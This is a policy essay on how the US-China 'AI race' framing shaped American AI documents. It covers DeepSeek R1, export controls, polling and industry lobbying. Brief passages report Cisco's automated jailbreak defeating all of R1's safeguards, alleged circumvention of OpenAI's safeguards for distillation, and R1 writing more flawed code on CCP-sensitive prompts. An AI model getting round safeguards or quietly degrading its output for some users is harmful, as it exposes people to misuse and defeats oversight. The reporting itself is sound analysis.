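On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 did about as well on standard tests as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Americans were already primed to interpret the news as part of a competition with China. Five days before the release, President Biden had said in his farewell address that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI, a line that Abiri quotes. The congressional commission had called for a new Manhattan Project two months before the release.

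Specialists noticed R1 at once, and the wider public noticed a week later. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) puts the peak of attention on 27 January. By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American App Store. That day Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips.

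### What the $5.6 million covered

Much of the alarm was about a price. According to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025), DeepSeek's claim to have trained its model for $5.6 million upended the assumption that cutting-edge AI would take billions of dollars. The figure is real, but it belongs to an earlier model. DeepSeek had published it a month before the sell-off, in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), as the cost of training V3, the base model from which it made R1. The calculation is short:

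2.788 million GPU hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

A GPU hour is one hour of work by one chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, so the total excludes the cost of buying the cluster. DeepSeek also stated that the total left out earlier research and trial experiments.

DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until September 2025. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists another 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000. More than two thirds of that went to an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero. Together, the two sums come to less than $5.9 million. Journalists often misdescribed the earlier figure, even when trying to correct it. CyberScoop said it covered R1's final training run but not the much larger foundational training, when it mostly covered the foundational training.

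*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks DeepSeek's claim against standard formulas. For a model of V3's size, they predict about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The low cost of the final run therefore needs no extraordinary explanation. DeepSeek's total spending, which this check does not cover, was far higher. High-Flyer, the trading firm behind DeepSeek, had invested at least $420 million and gave DeepSeek access to a computer with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

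The chips in the calculation were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the American export controls of October 2022. Nvidia could legally sell them to China until the US government tightened the rules a year later.

### Sputnik again

Within days of R1's release, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, though he added that cheaper methods could be a good thing. The Sputnik comparison implies that the United States is falling behind and also that it should spend more, since Americans remember the satellite mainly for the spending that followed.

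David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on 27 January that R1 showed Trump had been right to repeal Biden's AI order, which in his view had hamstrung American companies while China did nothing similar. R1 is poor evidence for this, because the order's main reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 34 times the estimate for V3. An American company could therefore have trained the same model without reporting it. R1 better supports the argument that a threshold based on computing power misses capable models.

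### The House committee's charges

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek on 16 April 2025, with the support of its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. The report made four charges, some with much stronger evidence than others.

| Charge | Documented | Inferred | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | DeepSeek stores users' data in China; researchers found links to China Mobile, a state telecoms company, in its login page | Chinese authorities receive the data | Whether American AI companies' own data collection is much better |
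| Censorship | The chatbot refuses or slants answers on subjects such as Taiwan | Beijing shapes the answers directly | How often it happens |
| Distillation | OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek staff had got round its safeguards to extract reasoning | R1 owes much of its ability to American models | Whether breaking a company's terms of use is "unlawful" |
| Restricted chips | DeepSeek trained on H800s | It owns about 60,000 Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled | Whether Nvidia did anything wrong |

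The House Select Committee on the CCP was more careful in its report than its leaders were in announcing it. The committee wrote that DeepSeek had altered or suppressed answers in 85% of cases involving politically sensitive topics, a figure from a test whose questions were chosen to be sensitive. The majority's announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), dropped that condition and gave the figure as "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses". The Democrats' version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), left the figure out.

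The wording of the distillation charge grew more certain in the same way. The committee judged distillation "highly likely", and the Democrats wrote that DeepSeek "was likely trained" on unlawfully obtained material, but the Republicans left out "likely". The intelligence and security agencies' advisory of September 2026 gave the charge firmer support, but the Republicans did not have that support in 2025.

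The accusation about chips mixes legal and illegal purchases. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. Nvidia had been free to sell all of these except the H100 to China at some point. It could sell the H20 until the day before the report came out, when the administration told it that it would need a licence. The estimate also covers all the chips DeepSeek had, not just those it used for R1. DeepSeek would have a motive to hide banned chips, but 2,048 H800s could have done the work it described for V3 in about two months.

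Nvidia replied that it follows the government's directions "to the letter", according to *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025). DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

Moolenaar returned to the episode in a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, stating as fact that DeepSeek steals from American AI companies and runs on restricted chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He also said Nvidia's internal records revealed that its engineers had helped DeepSeek train V3 efficiently. The records may well show this, but the two passages he quoted on V3's efficiency appear word for word in the technical report that DeepSeek had published more than a year earlier. One praises an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and the other gives the total of 2.788 million GPU hours.

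### One chip, opposite policies

Liu and Widder compared four sets of writing about DeepSeek from the months after the release: American government texts, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They traced three themes (sovereignty, scale and openness) across the four sets, linked each theme to something physical, such as a chip or a data centre, and summarised the dominant framing in each set.

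The American government saw the Nvidia chip as a chokepoint that was not fully closed, while Xinhuanet saw it as a symbol of a failed blockade. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on Zhihu who were pleased with R1 pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race reinforces itself: officials cite the race to justify export controls, Nvidia builds a weaker chip to comply, a Chinese company does well with that chip, and officials cite the result to justify more controls.

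The comparison is good evidence that people fitted R1 into stories they already had. But Liu and Widder also conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". That does not follow, because four groups can disagree about what a chip means while two governments are competing over it. Reddit and Zhihu users are also enthusiasts, so they are not a representative sample of either public.

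The policy debate followed the same pattern. *Echoes of Power* (2025) notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued after the release that export controls were crucial to keeping the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead. The House committee wanted wider controls, including on the H20 chip, and limits on remote access to data centres that use American chips. In April 2025 the administration was also considering penalties on DeepSeek and a ban on American users, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Xinhuanet presented R1 as proof that controls could not hold back Chinese AI and only forced Chinese companies to innovate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had a commercial interest in a similar conclusion, called the controls a failure in May 2025.

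R1 doesn't settle this argument, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money, which suggests that the controls did constrain it. R1 was also trained on chips that Washington had since restricted, so it was mostly a test of the 2022 rules. People who wanted to tighten or scrap the 2025 rules were extrapolating from results under the earlier ones.

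Liu and Widder found that American officials similarly used R1 to argue for more energy and faster construction of data centres. R1 might have been a reason to build less, since it suggested that a good model needs less computing power than people had thought. The officials' argument can still make sense, because cheaper AI may lead people to use far more of it, and Nvidia's value did pass $4 trillion by July 2025. But the same officials would presumably also have called for more construction if R1 had needed enormous computing power.

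### The safety results

R1 had a weakness that had little to do with who was ahead. At the end of January, researchers at Cisco, a networking company, reported that they had tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 with an automated jailbreak and that it had blocked none of them. DeepSeek had used 12,000 questions about harmlessness in training, but it cannot withdraw the model or repair every copy because anyone can download the weights. This weakness is a hazard by the substitution test because it would be just as serious in an American open-weight model.

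The House committee cited Cisco's article in a footnote to a sentence about data going to China. In a section on avoiding strategic surprise, it recommended that agencies evaluate frontier models "for safety and security". Its only other discussion of harmful content was half a sentence crediting American companies with limiting it.

When NIST published the government's own tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it listed their weakness to jailbreaks after the findings on performance and cost. Commerce Secretary Lutnick took the results to show that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That is fair advice for a company choosing a chatbot, but it does nothing to stop a criminal from picking a model because it is easy to misuse. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

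Safety flaws got more attention when someone could connect them to Beijing. In the 2026 letter, Moolenaar described a test by the security company CrowdStrike, in which R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. CrowdStrike could not find the cause. Moolenaar took the result as proof that a Chinese-controlled model treats the Chinese Communist Party's enemies differently. The flaws might also be an accidental side effect of political training. If so, R1 had an alignment failure that DeepSeek's engineers may not have known about.

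### Was the alarm reasonable?

Some of the alarm over R1 was reasonable. Few Americans had expected a little-known Chinese company to match OpenAI's newest kind of model within months. One American AI executive told the House committee that the American lead was closer to three months than to the eighteen that some in the industry claimed. Huot-Marchand quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found the attention justified "even if the conclusions some have drawn from its success are not". The think tank also credited DeepSeek with genuine breakthroughs.

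Officials who had assumed a long American lead were therefore right to shorten their estimates. R1 was much weaker evidence about Chinese intentions, since a private company's success does not show that the state is racing for AGI. It also gave everyone a reason to worry more about misuse, because a strong reasoning model with weak safeguards was now free to download. Officials loudly revised their estimates of the American lead but mostly neglected the greater risk of misuse.

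The policy conclusions are harder to defend as lessons learned from R1. Supporters and opponents of export controls both became more confident, though news that bears on a dispute should usually make somebody change sides. Each side may have reasoned correctly from its own assumptions about smuggling and innovation, but in that case the conclusions depend more on those assumptions than on R1.

### Kimi K3, eighteen months later

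Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 prompted similar commentary. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that it trailed only two American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in Artificial Analysis's ranking. Within days, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published "China has caught up in frontier AI", which put the gap at "a matter of weeks" instead of the usual six to eight months. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as being at a crossroads. In the Washington Examiner, *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse* (Raleigh, 2026) warned of dependency, censorship and Chinese leverage over the West.

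Discussion again began with rank and the question of who was winning, but testing was faster this time. The American government took eight months to publish its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, whereas the American and British governments both reported on Kimi K3's hacking abilities before the end of July. Their results undercut Fedasiuk's estimate, at least for hacking.

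## How hawkishness on China shapes the documents

When DeepSeek released R1, American officials had already been calling China the United States' main competitor for seven years. On this explanation, they applied their existing view of China to AI.

For more than a decade after September 2001, American strategy centred on terrorism. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, traces the return to great-power competition to two documents from the first Trump administration, the 2017 National Security Strategy and the 2018 National Defense Strategy. Biden kept that focus. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) notes that his 2022 strategy singled out China as the only rival with both the intent to remake the international order and a growing capability to do so. Intent and capability are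 also the two terms in Singer's formula.

Lower-level officials then cite the strategy to justify their own plans, so an office writing about AI has a ready-made reason why the subject matters. The shift also affects who writes the documents. New America, a think tank, observes that people who see technology mainly as a national contest want security and intelligence agencies to lead technology policy, and those agencies bring their own missions.

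The order of events doesn't show whether hawkishness on China led to worry about AI or the reverse. China published its AI plan in July 2017, five months before Trump's National Security Strategy, so worry about AI may have contributed to the turn against China.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, provides some evidence that views of China drive views of AI. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership in it more important, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that this worry came from broader attitudes to China. That is plausible, but RAND inferred it from the lack of correlation between knowledge of AI and worry about Chinese leadership, and did not compare the answers with people's feelings about China. The survey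 also took place only two months after the DeepSeek shock.

### The hawks' reasons

Hawks usually start with what China has already done. Kahl, who is a fairly moderate example, lists these concerns:

- **Cyber intrusions.** China has planted malicious software in American infrastructure, probably so that it could turn off the lights in a war.
- **Taiwan and the nearby seas.** China claims territory in ways that could bring it into conflict with American allies.
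- **Technology theft.** Many Americans think China grew rich partly by taking their intellectual property.
- **Surveillance and censorship.** If the world runs on Chinese AI, the Communist Party's values may come with it.

Kahl adds that Washington expected trade to make China more liberal, but that China instead became richer and more authoritarian. AI could make each of these problems worse. For instance, a model that finds software flaws would help Chinese hackers, and one that reads millions of messages would help censors.

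These are good reasons to dislike the prospect of a Chinese lead, but they are not evidence that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, says that story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". These reasons also do not make an accident at an American laboratory less likely.

Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* makes a more ambitious argument that does address accidents. Drexel accepts that AI could cause catastrophes and that this danger calls for cooperation between the superpowers, but thinks China will not cooperate in any meaningful way and that two nearly equal rivals would lower each other's standards. The paper therefore recommends that the United States reduce the risk by extending its lead as far as it can. Drexel also thinks China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic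 risk, so spreading American AI might prevent more harm than a limited agreement with Beijing.

The argument depends on American companies being careful with the lead they gain. Drexel acknowledges the fear that a race makes AI less safe, but replies that the race is already under way and there is no better option. This reply is weaker if small agreements are possible, and Biden and Xi made one in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

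Drexel's advice on communication may help explain why official documents say so little about hazards. Developing countries tend to hear American warnings about existential risk as an excuse to hold them back, and China encourages that suspicion. Drexel therefore wants Washington to promote a positive vision of AI abroad, emphasize risks less, and pursue AI safety norms more discreetly. An official who followed this advice could take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still leave it out of a public strategy.

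### What Congress gains

Underestimating a threat generally hurts politicians more than exaggerating it. Rosenberg traces the pattern to the late 1940s, when President Truman asked for money to contain communism in Europe and Republicans asked why he was doing less in China. In 1948 Truman approved aid to the Chinese Nationalists, although he had warned that it would be "pouring money down a rat hole". The Nationalists lost anyway, and his opponents blamed him. In the 2020 election, Trump called Biden weak on China, and Biden said China was manipulating Trump. Exaggeration can backfire. In 2012, Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the top geopolitical threat. But Rosenberg finds that being tough on China has rarely backfired so far.

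Members of Congress introduced six times as many bills about China in 2021 as in 2013. In 2023 the House set up the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Its first chairman, Mike Gallagher, said it was meant to "win this new Cold War with Communist China". The committee can investigate but cannot send bills to the House floor, so it mainly holds hearings and publishes letters and reports, like the one on DeepSeek. The State Department and the CIA have also set up offices devoted to China. Congress has no comparable committee on AI accidents, so nobody there has to produce a report on them.

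Politicians also invoke China to pass laws about other things. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the researcher Samm Sacks calls this an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Representative Ted Yoho had run for Congress to abolish foreign aid, yet he supported the BUILD Act of 2018, which created an agency to finance development abroad. "It is all about China," he explained. Senator Todd Young argued for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, by warning that the United States might fall behind a government that does not value liberty. Democrats have the same incentive. Third Way's *Top Takeaways on US China Polling* (2025) told them they had a "clear opening" to show voters they were serious about competing with China on clean energy.

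A sponsor who uses competition with China to win support for a bill may have to drop provisions that do not fit that argument. Rosenberg gives the example of civil rights campaigners, who argued during the Cold War that segregation helped Soviet propaganda. This argument helped end legal segregation, but a scholar Rosenberg cites thinks it also pushed aside economic equality, which opponents could call communist. Some AI safety proposals could be dropped in a similar way. Testing Chinese models for hidden instructions fits the argument about China well, but a rule on how American laboratories must contain their own models fits badly because opponents can say it helps China. This would explain why the passages on hazards in recent documents so often concern foreign models.

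### What Biden's officials said

Two days before Biden left office, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that every background conversation with his senior team came back to China. The officials mentioned ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the article summarized their attitude as "Nothing else matters" and reported that in private they described all their decisions as meant to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

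If this is accurate, the hazard passages in Biden's documents were sincere but secondary. However, the journalists qualified the claim with "basically", and they were paraphrasing unnamed people without saying who said what. Their account does fit the administration's actions, since it was still tightening chip export controls in its final days. It also fits a 2022 exercise described in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had officials plan for an AI arms race with China, with outcomes ranging from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI.

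But Sullivan, the one official quoted by name in the Axios column, had concerns besides China. He warned of "extremely powerful and lethal weapons" in many more hands, and thought Trump should try to agree a global framework for AI with Xi. Five days earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025), reporters had asked him to name the greatest threat to national security. He said that China or Russia would be the easy answer, but named the speed and scale of AI's effects instead. A year later, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he wrote that it was too risky for either country to race ahead without discussing the dangers with the other.

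The October 2024 memorandum also required work on AI hazards, which would have made no sense if beating China were the only aim. Biden's team most likely cared about both safety and competition and put competition first when the two conflicted, though only the internal papers could confirm this.

### What voters think

Public hostility to China peaked before the most emphatic AI documents appeared. Silver and Clancy (2026), in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, report these figures from Pew Research Center surveys:

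| Year | Unfavourable view of China | Call China an enemy | Republicans who do | Democrats who do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 83% | 38% | 53% | 27% |
| 2024 | 81% | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| 2025 | 77% | 33% | 45% | 22% |
| 2026 | 71% | 28% | 44% | 14% |

Other pollsters found the same change. In 2023, 58% of Americans told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that China's rise was a critical threat, the highest share since the Council began asking in 1990. By July 2025, the Council found that 53% preferred friendly cooperation with China to limiting its power, the first such majority since 2019.

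Threat assessments did not soften between 2024 and 2026 as public opinion on China did. The agencies dropped the words "almost certainly" and stated China's aim as a fact. The assessments may still follow Republican opinion, which hardly changed after 2025, because a Republican administration answers mainly to Republicans. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. Of the 3,488 adults surveyed, 36% thought China was ahead and only 12% thought the United States was, whereas CAISI's tests show the United States ahead.

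Voters also seem to want more regulation than the documents offer. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 78% preferred mandatory safety standards and 8% preferred no regulation, though the question did not mention China. The poll also found that 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that loss of control was a serious risk that Congress should address. Those figures may be inflated, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them.

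*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. When the consultancy Engagious tested arguments on voters (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026), some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so their worry about China did not lead them to favour racing.

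*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) uses the RAND survey and finds that worry about China is linked to some differences in whom people would trust to run the most capable systems. Each extra point of concern on a ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14%, but had no significant effect on support for a multinational partnership.

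### Experiments on the race framing

Polls cannot show whether the competition framing changes anyone's mind unless researchers vary the framing at random. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did something close to this in a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019, which they describe in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They gave some participants one of three short news articles. One quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking. Participants then rated two policies, more investment in military AI and more cooperation with China.

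Only the Musk article had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, though a percentage change on an agreement scale is hard to interpret. The Hawking article carried a similar warning and had little effect, so who gave the warning may have mattered, or the result may be partly due to chance. The official's call to stay ahead did not noticeably raise support for military AI either. But everyone in the study, including those who read no article, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not measure the effect of mentioning a race.

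Nobody seems to have published a large experiment since then that varies the race framing and measures support for AI regulation. The closest later studies measure other things. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries (including 2,012 Americans) pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals with randomly chosen features. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Americans shared this preference, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Well-educated, high-earning professionals, the group most officials come from, favoured safety less strongly than others did.

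Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* reports a pilot with 199 Americans that varied who owned a technology, either AI or electric vehicles. Average support for encouraging the technology's use was 3.5 when it was domestic and 2.6 when a competitor country owned it. This suggests that rivalry makes people wary of foreign products, but it doesn't show that they want fewer rules for American ones.

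### The same race with different chip rules

The change of president in 2025 helps show how much the competition framing depends on hawkishness toward China, because Trump kept the framing while relaxing part of Biden's chip policy. In July 2025 the administration said it would let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, three months after restricting them. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Nvidia still could not sell its newest chips to China.

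Both administrations justified their policies as ways to beat China in the AI race, so the race framing didn't settle whether to sell it chips. Biden's officials wanted to deny China computing power, while Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers hooked on American technology. When Tina Nguyen of The Verge put the Republican case to Sullivan, he replied that Nvidia would get more orders in the short term while "contributing to a competitor that is going to squeeze them over time".

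The language stayed hawkish even as the rules softened. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, at an event on export controls, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast the US as a superhero and China as a supervillain (Quaggin 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*).

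China may have become less important in the president's wider strategy. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan says China ranks much lower in Trump's National Security Strategy than it did under Biden, behind concerns such as immigration. Sullivan is not a neutral judge of his successors, and Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods were unfriendly. Still, Kahl doubts that Trump personally believed in great-power competition even in 2017.

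Hawkishness therefore explains documents from Congress better than those from the White House. In Congress, both parties gain from being tough on China, and Mast introduced a bill to let lawmakers block chip sales that a president of his own party had allowed. Trump's advisers, however, wrote of a race for global dominance in July 2025, the same month they agreed to sell AI chips to China.

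## How industry influences the framing

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump to let the company sell its H20 chips to China again. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang argued that the United States would be better off if China depended on American chips. Trump agreed, which annoyed many national security experts in Washington. Some critics see a pattern in such episodes. A government that believes it is in a race buys more AI, makes data centres easier to build and hesitates to regulate. Companies therefore have good reason to encourage that belief and to define winning in a way that suits them.

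Companies might have created the competition framing, amplified a view that officials already held, or exploited that view to get something specific. These claims are easy to confuse because the same speech or advertisement can seem to support all three.

### The main study

The most detailed study, "When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies have used the race with China to promote the policies they want, from military partnerships to lighter regulation. In a Transformer article on the AI race based largely on this work, one co-author accepted that some people who talk of a race are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

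This kind of tracing can show who said what, when, and what they stood to gain, but not how a government document would have read without the lobbying. It also tends to miss cases where a company lobbied without mentioning China, or mentioned China and did not get what it wanted. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter control of large technology companies, had made a similar argument in 2023, describing the supposed arms race with China as a standard defence against regulation.

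These critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation known until recently as Open Philanthropy, and its editor, Shakeel Hashim, co-wrote the study. The foundation also funds the centre that employs the article's writer. It has funded CSET, which counted race stories in the press, and RAND, which surveyed Americans about AI leadership. The article discloses these ties.

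### Commission seats and government jobs

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the President. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission. The other fourteen members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI researchers from Microsoft and Google, so a third of the commission came from large technology companies. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he was chairman.

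In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Spending rose, but by much less. Transformer puts the Pentagon's AI budget request at roughly $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. The commission also addressed hazards, asking for better testing of military AI and for the United States to affirm publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

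This is the clearest case of companies helping to write a national security document, but they may not have changed its message. The vice-chairman, Robert Work, had already argued for military AI as a way to stay ahead of China and Russia when he was deputy defence secretary under Obama.

People also move between companies and government. Several of Trump's AI advisers came from technology investment or AI companies. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells data and software to the Pentagon. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI until March 2026, is a venture capitalist. But Kratsios worked on AI policy in Trump's first White House before joining Scale, so his view of AI as a national contest is unlikely to have come from the company.

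Under Biden, some of the important moves were from government to industry. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on the National Security Council and later became head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. A company that hires an official after the policy is in place may be rewarding the official's view or buying expertise, but it did not give the official that view. The prospect of such a job could still influence officials while they are in government, and that is very hard to detect.

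### Contracts

Defence companies have the most direct motive to present AI as a competition. Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company, has argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion, though the government may spend less.

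The companies that build frontier models have less to gain from military contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* puts private American investment in AI at nearly $300 billion in 2025. It puts federal AI contracts at just over $7 billion in 2026, about a fortieth as much. For most of the industry, rules on chips, data centres and model releases are worth far more than military sales.

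### Testimony

Technology executives were using China as an argument against regulation years before ChatGPT. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of themes in Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, describes a second version of the argument, in which some witnesses presented heavy regulation as a Chinese approach rather than warning that it would help China win. Rijul Gupta, the head of the start-up DeepMedia AI, agreed that "something needs to be done" but cautioned senators against adopting rules like China's. Industry witnesses linked American values to unhindered development, and several senators then took up the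 theme.

That sequence is some evidence of amplification, but senators ask most of their questions after witnesses have spoken, so they will often seem to be following the witnesses. In other hearings, politicians used the language of competition first. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* describes one at which John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, called for a "decisive lead in the AI race" before Dmitri Alperovitch, a witness from a think tank, said much the same. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, which Abiri cites, both parties used the race language. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

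### Submissions, advertisements and campaign money

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on what became the AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission, and Transformer found that the company invoked China to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and freer use of copyrighted material for training.

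The published plan gave OpenAI much of this, including support for data centres and government adoption, but it did not change copyright law. The submission can explain only part of the plan's framing, because Trump had already made American "global AI dominance" the goal when he ordered officials to draw up the plan in January. Companies wrote their submissions in March, knowing what the administration wanted to hear.

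The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had each given $1 million to the inauguration fund, which raised a record $239 million.

Campaign spending is much larger. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that it said would help China gain AI superiority. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes an offshoot, Build American AI, that planned to spend millions on advertisements and does not have to name its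 donors. Anthropic put $20 million into a rival effort to elect candidates who favour safeguards.

This money probably did not win public support. Democrats won sweeping victories in the November 2026 midterm elections, after a campaign in which AI was unpopular. *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) reported that the White House then called off a meeting of its technology advisers.

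### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and be able to shut the model down.

Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that SB 1047, a state AI bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI also opposed the bill and argued that AI's importance to national security and competitiveness made regulation a job for Congress.

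But competition with China was only one of the opponents' arguments. They also said the bill would burden start-ups, expose developers to lawsuits over other people's misuse, and discourage companies from releasing open-weight models. The industry was also divided. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, said California should probably pass the bill, and after it was amended, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

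Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for other reasons, mainly that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's V3, released three months later, would have fallen far below both thresholds, which gives his objection some support. The campaign is good evidence that companies exploit the competition framing, but not that the framing led to the veto. Newsom may have cared more about companies leaving California than about China, and the lobbying could have influenced him through that concern.

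### The order Trump postponed

The second case involves a national security document and a president who gave China as his reason. In spring 2026, officials drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company declined to release it publicly. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The draft stated that it did not create a mandatory licence.

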